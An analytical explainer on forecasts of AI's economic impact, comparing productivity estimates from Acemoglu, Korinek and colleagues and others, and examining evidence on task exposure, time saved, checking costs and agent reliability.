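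Korinek and colleagues assume that investment expands the capital stock by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less, but argue that investors around the world can finance data centers and that companies can build them in a year or two. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, GDP would be 6.4 percent higher in 2030 and the average wage 1.6 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, GDP would be 10 percent higher and the average wage 5.6 percent higher. By Hulten's theorem, the TFP gain would be about the same in all these cases.

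Acemoglu also expects GDP to rise by more than TFP. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he estimates that GDP will gain 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, or 1.7 to 2.4 times his TFP figure. In the Anthropic scenario, the ratio is 2.7.

### The three Anthropic scenarios

In the table, the gains in TFP, capital, GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which 62 percent of American workers hold.

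| Start of 2030 | Modest | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
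| **Results** | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

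Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain by 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher, but workers receive 45 percent of it instead of 60 percent. Their total income therefore barely changes (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598), and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues base the starting values for 2026 on data about AI use, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. The paper comes from a company that sells language models. The model stops in 2030 mainly because it covers only cognitive work and so excludes any rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, policy responses and the value of what people do with AI at home.

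Anthropic also lists criticisms from outside economists that the paper has not resolved. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Several wanted the paper to state more clearly that its model leaves out the boost to demand from building data centers. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

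### Other forecasts of this kind

Many other forecasters have used the same or a similar approach. The table shows their results as both TFP and labor productivity. Figures marked ≈ are converted using the ratio of 1.5 implied by the OECD's two figures. The details of the forecasts come from Cunningham's summaries, which cover work by Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues for the European Central Bank and by the consulting firm McKinsey, among others.

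| Forecast | Economy | TFP, points a year | Labor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.07 | ≈ 0.1 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | US | 0.15 | ≈ 0.2 |
| IMF staff | Europe | 0.2 | ≈ 0.3 |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | euro area | 0.29 | ≈ 0.4 |
| McKinsey | world | ≈ 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.6 |
| OECD, 2024 | US | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | US and UK | ≈ 0.3–0.9 | 0.4–1.3 |
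| Aghion and Bunel | advanced economies | 0.68 | ≈ 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US | ≈ 1.0 | 1.5 |

The low forecasts share methods and assumptions. The IMF staff study starts with Acemoglu's exposure, adoption and savings figures and adapts them to Europe. Arnon, like Acemoglu, assumes that firms will eventually automate 23 percent of exposed work. However, he starts from a higher exposure of about 40 percent and lets the labor cost saving rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. Bergeaud and colleagues used Acemoglu's framework but had the language model GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks. They estimated a gain of 3.5 percent over ten years, then lowered it to 2.9 percent to account for each country's readiness to use AI. If the 23 percent assumption is too low, it makes several of these forecasts too low.

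Goldman Sachs reached a much higher estimate mainly by assuming that AI will do more of the work. Its economists assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They also assumed it would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, and assist them where it could do between 10 and 49 percent. Under these assumptions, AI could take over as much as a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. The bank's estimate of 1.5 points also applies only after AI is widely adopted.

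The OECD economists add two effects to the basic calculation. When AI makes one industry more productive, its customers in other industries also pay less, which increases the total gain. But industries with little productivity growth tend to become a larger part of the economy as their relative prices rise, which holds back average productivity growth. The economists' US estimate has risen with each version. In 2024 it was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) reports 0.3 to 0.7 by spring 2025, and a later abstract, reproduced in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), gives 0.3 to 0.9.

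Forecast gains also depend on a country's mix of industries. The OECD expects gains up to 50 percent smaller in some G7 countries than in the United States and Britain, which specialize more in finance and other knowledge work. In the IMF staff's preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2 percent over five years, more than four times as much as Romania.

Readers comparing these studies still have to check whether each figure is annual or a total over several years. Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton forecast with forecasts of about 1.5 points a year, which they treat as comparable to their middle scenario. But Arnon's Penn Wharton figure of 1.5 percent is a total for the years to 2035, which puts it closer to their modest scenario.

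### What the calculation leaves out

These forecasts count savings on work that people already do. A new medicine or a new kind of software does not make any existing task cheaper, so it adds nothing to the total. Arnon warns that his projections exclude new products and improvements in quality. The calculation also does not subtract the harm AI does to people when it raises measured output. Acemoglu discusses the possibility that some new AI tasks have negative social value.

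Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on science and invention, and say that this may make their estimate too low. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system for studying proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. They point out that a list of several million possible materials is of little use until somebody tests them in a laboratory. Weak competition could instead make the estimate too high, since a few large companies dominate the data and computing power that AI depends on.

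Korinek and colleagues do include research, and find that the extra research due to AI adds little by 2030. In their model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research spending also rises by 5 percent, and the growth that comes from new ideas rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. If research stayed at that higher level, the difference would eventually reach about 10 percent, but this would take decades. Research does not improve AI itself in the model, so Korinek and colleagues regard the effect as a lower bound. Leaving out science is therefore easier to defend in a five-year forecast than in a twenty-year one.

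The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection to Acemoglu's draft. He argued that AI, like international trade, could bring much of its benefit by driving the least productive firms out of business, and that Acemoglu had not considered this. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which moving workers and customers between firms brings almost no gain. Real economies are less efficient, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that the gain from factories expanding because of American railroads was larger than the direct saving on transport. Nobody has shown that language models will have a similar effect, and the models could also strengthen large firms that face little competition.

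*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excluding the most important ones. It is fair to object that people apply the 0.66 percent figure too widely, but this does not show that the figure is wrong as an estimate of savings on existing tasks. When asked where new tasks for people would come from, Acemoglu told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet".

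Acemoglu also gives a reason to expect less than 0.66 percent. The early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn because it is clear whether the result is good. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, which makes it hard for AI to learn from examples of good work. A doctor treating a patient with several illnesses, for instance, may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. In the 2024 draft, allowing for such tasks lowered the upper limit from 0.71 to 0.53 percent. Even if he is right about hard tasks, this reduction of a quarter is much smaller than the effect of choosing 60 percent exposure instead of 20.

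## How much work language models can do, and how much time they save

Exposure explains nearly half of the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, and the saving per task explains about another sixth. To estimate exposure, researchers rate descriptions of tasks, look at what people already use language models for, or give the models real assignments. To estimate the saving, they usually compare people working with and without AI. All these measurements describe the models of a particular year, but forecasters have often kept using them long after better models came out.

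### Ratings of occupational tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the ratings behind Acemoglu's figure of 20 percent and many later forecasts. The ratings cover tasks from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. One task of a computer systems engineer, for example, is to monitor a system for potential problems. For each task, human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. They separated tasks that need only a chatbot from those that also need software built around the model, such as a program that searches a company's files.

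The results depend heavily on that extra software. A chatbot alone could speed up about 15 percent of tasks this much, while a model with added software could do so for 47 to 56 percent. Human raters judged that 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49 percent did when the raters included added software and other kinds of generative AI. Researchers who use these ratings often count tasks that need extra software at half weight.

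These ratings are out of date. The instructions told raters to imagine the GPT-3.5 models then available in ChatGPT, although early experience with GPT-4 had also influenced the researchers. Raters had to assume that a model could read only about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 96 percent on a test of retrieving details from texts of 512,000 to one million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The newer model can also search the web and operate other programs by itself, so it includes much of what Eloundou and colleagues treated as hypothetical software.

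More recent ratings have a different weakness because they can credit models with work they could do only in ideal conditions. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to correct this by having a language model simulate a worker. The simulated worker breaks a task into steps, estimates how long each one takes, and works out how much time a chatbot would save on the task. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, a conventional rating put the time saved at 80 to 100 percent. The simulated worker estimated less than 25 percent, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems is little help with updating a waiting list and calling guests.

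By this method, chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6 percent of occupations, compared with 68.7 percent by the conventional method. Physical work was the most common obstacle, followed by privacy rules and company software that the chatbot could not access. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could get around some of these obstacles, but Wan and colleagues considered only chatbots. Their estimates also come from a language model's account of a job, and nobody timed real workers to check them.

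### What people already use AI for

In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured exposure from records of how people use Claude. They counted a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and enough people used Claude for it at work. A covered task got full weight if Claude mostly did it outright and half weight if Claude mostly assisted. They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

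Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry workers have 67 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have none. In computing and mathematical jobs as a group, coverage is 33 percent, although the 2023 ratings imply that AI could speed up 94 percent of the work. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from this measure, which averages 22 percent of task time in cognitive occupations, 1 percent in all others, and 14 percent overall.

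The 14 percent is a low estimate of what AI could do. It excludes tasks for which few people use Claude, counts assistance at half weight, and relies on data from late 2025. People may also not use AI for tasks it can do. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude authorize a prescription refill, although they agree with the rating that a language model could speed this up. Wan and colleagues found 7,159 tasks on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, and 79 percent of them had little or no Claude use. The older ratings at least identified the right kinds of work, since Eloundou and colleagues had marked 97 percent of the tasks that people brought to Claude as feasible.

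The adoption share in a forecast has to match the measure of exposure. Korinek and colleagues estimate current use at 1.4 percent of all work by multiplying 14 percent exposure by 10 percent adoption. A forecaster who prefers an exposure of 50 percent must lower the adoption share to 2.8 percent to describe the same amount of AI use. Keeping adoption at 10 percent would put current use at 5 percent of all work, more than three times their estimate.

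### Tests on real work

OpenAI's GDPval test gives models assignments from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. One assignment is to draw up a stage plan for a touring band, including microphones, monitors and cables. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the test launched in September 2025, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5.

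OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra, but it reported a score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multistep work in business software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 percent. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the GDPval assignments, but it compares models with each other instead of with people. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, against 1600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82 percent of comparisons between the two, but the ratings don't measure how either would do against a professional.

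Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a much harder test of 240 projects from the freelance market, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page that tracks the results, puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. Human evaluators count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

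The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. US government restrictions ended the testers' access to the model after 218 projects, but its score would have been 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the others.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval but only 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The index's freelance projects are long and often call for video, audio or three-dimensional designs, where one serious flaw can make the whole delivery unacceptable. An agent that does most of a project well and leaves the rest to a person scores zero, even though it may have saved that person days of work. GDPval is more lenient, but an AI that produces a good stage plan can't necessarily do the rest of a sound technician's job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks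 tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise, but they consider the assignments too self-contained for even a very high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

Neither score can be used directly as the exposure figure in a forecast, because GDPval covers fewer than 5 percent of US occupations and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that clients can buy online. Wan and colleagues have built cheaper tests, called EconEvals, for all 2,087 work activities in O*NET. Their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, whereas they estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000. The two tests rank models fairly similarly within an occupation (a correlation of 0.67). But the published EconEvals scores cover only ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, and leave out some of the most expensive models from that period.

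### What happens when a forecast freezes capability

A ten-year forecast that keeps exposure at its starting level assumes that language models will stop improving. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, exposure instead rises to between 20 and 50 percent by 2030. If Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, raising exposure from 20 to 50 percent would increase his ten-year TFP gain from 0.66 to 1.7 percent.

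The error grows when a forecaster holds several inputs fixed, because the formula multiplies them. Suppose that over ten years exposure doubles from 20 to 40 percent and the log gain per task doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. A forecast that uses the starting values gives only a quarter of the true effect. Using averages for the decade would still underestimate the effect, because the economy's gain after ten years depends on what AI can do by then.

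Extending a recent trend in test scores can be just as misleading. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, and another rise of that size would take it past 100 percent. Exposure also has a ceiling, which Korinek and colleagues set at 62 percent, the share of workers in cognitive occupations. The last tasks to become exposed are also likely to be the hardest, so AI may save less time on them at first. A reasonable forecast therefore has exposure rising quickly for some years and then leveling off, and gives a date for every value.

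### Early experiments on time saved

Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent is the average of two experiments with models that are now obsolete. In the first, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing assignments from their own fields, such as press releases, reports and delicate emails. Everyone did the first assignment without AI, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and evaluators graded their work 18 percent higher, with the weakest writers benefiting most.

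In the second study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support agents at a software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour according to the 2023 draft, and 15 percent more according to the final version. New and less skilled agents resolved about a third more, while the most experienced improved very little.

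One result measures time saved and the other measures output per hour. Taking 40 percent less time means producing 67 percent more per hour (1/0.6), a log gain of 0.51. Resolving 14 percent more problems per hour means spending 12 percent less time on each, a log gain of 0.13. The difference in units hardly affects Acemoglu's average, which falls from 27 to 26 percent when the customer service result is converted to time saved. It matters little for Aghion and Bunel too, because the programming experiment they add also measured time. Converting only the customer service result lowers their 40 percent to about 39. Their figure would fall to 29 percent if all three experiments had measured output per hour.

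### When AI slowed programmers down

Most early trials with programmers found large time savings. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites speedups of 21 to 56 percent on isolated tasks. But a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The 16 developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the coding tool Cursor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

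The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Forecasters should therefore be wary of surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings. The slowdown applies to a narrow group, since these developers had high standards for their code and knew it extremely well, and a model helps much less when someone already knows what to change and where.

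METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Trials like this get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, and METR was already having trouble finding people willing to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a great deal on those tasks, so METR considered its estimates too low and decided to redesign the experiment.

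### How the gain changes with better models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much more people gain from newer models. The study randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Most came from an online platform for research participants, and a screening test excluded about 90 percent of applicants. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract with a supplier, took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced peers rated it at least 5 out of 7.

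Each additional year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8 percent. Participants earned 81 percent more basic pay per minute with AI than without it, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. The improvement was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing. For work that required several steps in other programs, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the improvement was 4.8 percent a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This second result probably understates what current agents can do, because participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools.

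The 8 percent figure is less precise than it looks. Merali dates each model by the number of months since November 2022 and assigns zero months to people without AI, so the trend may partly reflect the difference between having AI and not having it. The trend also fits poorly with the gain in earnings. It implies that a model released two and a half years after November 2022 would save about 19 percent of the time, whereas earning 81 percent more per minute would ordinarily mean saving 45 percent. Some of the gap may come from averaging pay per minute, because people who finish very quickly have a large influence on that average.

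On analysis and writing, the strongest models working alone were graded above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. People who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of which model they used, because they improved the output of weak models but made the output of strong ones worse. If this is common outside the experiment, better models will do little to improve the quality of companies' work until employees learn when to leave the output unchanged.

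Merali then put these results into Acemoglu's formula and forecast a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. The calculation starts from the 81 percent gain, adds five years of progress to reach 175 percent, and multiplies:

0.199 (exposure) × 1.751 (gain) × 0.57 (labor's share) = 0.199.

But the formula uses the percentage fall in cost, which cannot exceed 100. Producing 175 percent more per hour means taking 64 percent less time, and using that figure lowers the forecast to 7.2 percent. The method used by Korinek and colleagues, which takes the log of the gain (1.01 here), gives 11.5 percent. Merali also leaves out the adoption share, arguing that running AI costs very little compared with professional wages. Restoring Acemoglu's adoption share of 23 percent lowers the two results to 1.7 and 2.6 percent. Both are still well above Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 percent, mainly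 because Merali starts from a larger gain per task and assumes that models will keep improving.

### Estimates from conversations with Claude

In 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated a much larger gain per task without running an experiment. They had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task with and without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 percent, equivalent to the log gain of 1.6 that Korinek and colleagues compare with their own lower values. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that if such use spread through the economy over ten years, it would raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, even without better models.

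If capital keeps pace with output, labor productivity rises by roughly the share of work done with AI times the log gain. If the rise is 18 percent over ten years and the log gain is 1.6, then AI is used for about 11 percent of all work (0.18/1.6), close to the 12 percent in the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues. With a log gain of 0.40, the same share of work would add only 0.45 percentage points a year.

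The figure of 1.6 is probably too high for this purpose. People bring Claude tasks they expect it to help with, and the conversations do not show how long they later spend checking and correcting the answers. Some tasks would never have been worth a professional's time, so AI did not save the hours that Claude estimated. For example, a lawyer who has Claude summarize forty old cases out of curiosity has not saved a week of work. On the other hand, experiments may miss the gains of people who have reorganized their work around AI, because they usually give participants an unfamiliar tool and a fixed assignment.

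### Why time saved is not output

Even an accurate measure of the time saved on one task is a poor guide to how much more a worker can produce overall. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, a week's work takes 73 percent as long (2/3 + 1/15), so the programmer can produce 36 percent more. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 50 percent. The programmer may also use the saved time to polish the work or work fewer hours, rather than to produce more.

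A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Developers made an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers attributed a 46 percent increase to AI when they compared developers with colleagues in the same month to remove trends that affected everybody. Two other methods gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers argue that these understate a benefit that grows with use.

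Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of changes. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer had twice as many changes to check, and monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, one of the AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The gain was 44 percent in newer parts of the company's code and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older parts. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable place for AI and stress that they did not measure what the additional code was worth.

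Other evidence suggests that much of the extra activity never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. The log gain is 1.03 for activity and 0.26 for releases, so a forecast based on activity would predict about four times as large an effect on productivity as one based on releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since they can range from a new product to a spelling correction, but they are closer to what a software company sells.

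### Choosing a range for each input

The table gives ranges for the end of a ten-year forecast period that starts in late 2026. The last row shows what these ranges imply if people use AI for 40 percent of exposed work and labor receives 60 percent of income, as in the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Log gain where people use AI | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
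| The same gain as output per hour | +16% | +49% | +172% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 3.9% | 15% |

The low value for exposure is the one Acemoglu took from the 2023 ratings. It would be right only if a decade of further progress added almost nothing to the range of work that language models can usefully do, so it is better as a floor than as a central estimate. The middle value is close to the share of O*NET tasks (7,159 of about 18,800) on which Wan and colleagues find that a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time. This share isn't weighted by pay, and agents could already raise it. The high value includes nearly all cognitive work but no physical work.

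The low value for the gain is about what Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in customer support. The slowdown METR measured shows that the gain can be negative in particular jobs, but a negative average over ten years is unlikely, because people would eventually stop using a tool that wasted their time. The middle value matches the main estimate from He and colleagues, a 46 percent increase, which is a log gain of 0.38. It also lies within the range of 0.30 to 0.45 that Korinek and colleagues use to start their scenarios. It is somewhat high if software releases are a better guide than code changes. The high value is roughly what ten years of Merali's trend would add to a gain of 0.2 today. It is well below the 1.6 estimated from conversations with Claude.

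Broad exposure usually means a smaller average saving, so an exposure of 60 percent fits better with the middle gain, which gives a TFP increase of about 6 percent. The 15 percent in the last column requires models to become very good at work on which they now save little time. The size of a gain also depends on its units. In the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, an entry of 0.40 means 40 percent less cost per task on the setting for Acemoglu's method, which takes a percentage cost saving, and 33 percent less on the setting for Korinek and colleagues' method, which takes a log gain.

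The high end of the range for the gain is nearly seven times the low end, compared with three times for exposure, so better evidence on the gain would narrow a forecast most. The most useful evidence would come from trials that give current agents to experienced workers for months and count finished products, though METR's experience suggests that few of those workers will now agree to work without them.

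## Reliability and the cost of checking

When researchers time workers until they hand in acceptable work, the measurements include the time spent correcting the AI's output. An estimate based on how quickly a model produces a draft omits this correction time, which can cancel most of the time saved.

### The net saving on one task

Suppose a task takes a person T minutes. Instructing the AI takes p minutes, checking its work takes r minutes, and the work is usable with probability q. When it isn't usable, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time saved is

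q × T − p − r.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and handing it to a model takes 5 minutes of writing instructions and 10 minutes of checking the output. If the output is usable 90% of the time, and the person does the task themselves when it isn't, the model saves 39 minutes per task on average. At 70% it saves 27 minutes. At 25% it saves nothing, because the person spends 15 minutes on every task to avoid an hour's work on one in four. An estimate that counted only the time spent writing instructions would put the saving at 55 minutes in all three cases.

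Work that is usable 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9) gives a log gain of 1.05, in the units of the previous section. At 70 percent, the gain is 0.60. The middle value suggested in that section, 0.40, corresponds to work that is usable only 58 percent of the time.

The time a check takes can matter as much as the success rate. If checking a brief takes a lawyer 40 minutes instead of 10 because every citation has to be looked up, the saving at q = 0.9 falls from 39 minutes to 9. But people can often repair faulty work. If a repair takes 20 minutes, the saving at q = 0.7 rises from 27 minutes to 39.

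### Errors that nobody catches

The formula holds only if the check finds every error. If the check can miss errors, the forecaster should also subtract m × C, where m is the chance that an error gets through and C is the cost of that error.

Suppose the worker's time is worth $1 a minute, so the 39 minutes saved are worth $39, and 1 percent of the results contain an error that nobody notices. If each error costs $500, the expected saving falls by $5, and if each costs $3,900, it falls to zero. If the error is a missing clause that costs a bank $100,000 on a loan contract, the expected loss is $1,000 per contract, about 25 times the value of the time saved. People make such errors too, so only the difference between the AI's error rate and theirs should count. If the AI makes fewer errors, that difference adds to the saving.

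The cost of an error also determines how much checking is worthwhile. Another ten minutes of checking that cuts the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $2,000. When the AI's work is usable 99 percent of the time, a task with a full check takes 15.6 minutes on average, including the occasional redo. Without the check it takes 5 minutes, so skipping the check is cheaper if an error costs less than about $1,060. An error may cost less than that in a summary for colleagues, but not in the loan contract. A worker who checks everything produces about four times as much per hour as one without AI, and a worker who can safely stop checking produces twelve times as much. Much of the value of very reliable models would therefore come from the time people save by not checking.

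### Many steps in a row

An agent that carries out a long task can fail at any step. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^20. That probability is 36 percent when each step is 95 percent reliable, 82 percent at 99 percent, and 98 percent at 99.9 percent.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. Suppose instead that the agent notices nine out of ten failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success. The reliability of each step then rises from 95 to 99.3 percent, and the chance of finishing all 20 rises from 36 to 86 percent. Programming suits agents partly because a failed test reveals many mistakes immediately. Correction doesn't help when the mistake is discovered only much later, or when the agent cannot undo the step, as with a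 payment or an email to a client.

Trying again also helps only if the failure was partly bad luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50 percent. Three attempts would raise that to 87.5 percent if every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, but with this pattern they would raise it to only 62.5 percent. Someone would still have to identify a successful attempt.

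*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examines how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent. Reliability had improved moderately on τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, and hardly at all on GAIA, which asks questions that require web searches and other tools. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely.

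An agent's inconsistency across attempts matters more for some uses than for others. If each attempt independently has a 70 percent chance of success, the agent will succeed at least once in four attempts 99 percent of the time, but in all four only 24 percent of the time. Such an agent is very useful to a designer who can choose the best of four drafts, but less useful to a company whose agent gives each customer one answer. The company has little reason to skip checking an answer just because the previous one was good.

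### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs for them. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent. Both horizons refer to the human expert's time, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster.

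Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the 50 percent horizon divided by the 80 percent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
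| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

These estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50 percent success, and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80 percent.

The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons have been growing at similar rates, with the 50 percent horizon doubling about every 129 days. If a model's 50 percent horizon is 5.6 times its 80 percent horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, then at that pace the 80 percent horizon will reach the length of today's 50 percent horizon in about ten and a half months. A forecaster who needs work to be right four times in five should therefore expect to wait most of a year longer than the 50 percent figures suggest.

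Many jobs need reliability far above 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Mythos Preview to 99 percent would give a horizon of between three and four minutes, but the curve is unreliable for tasks that short. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

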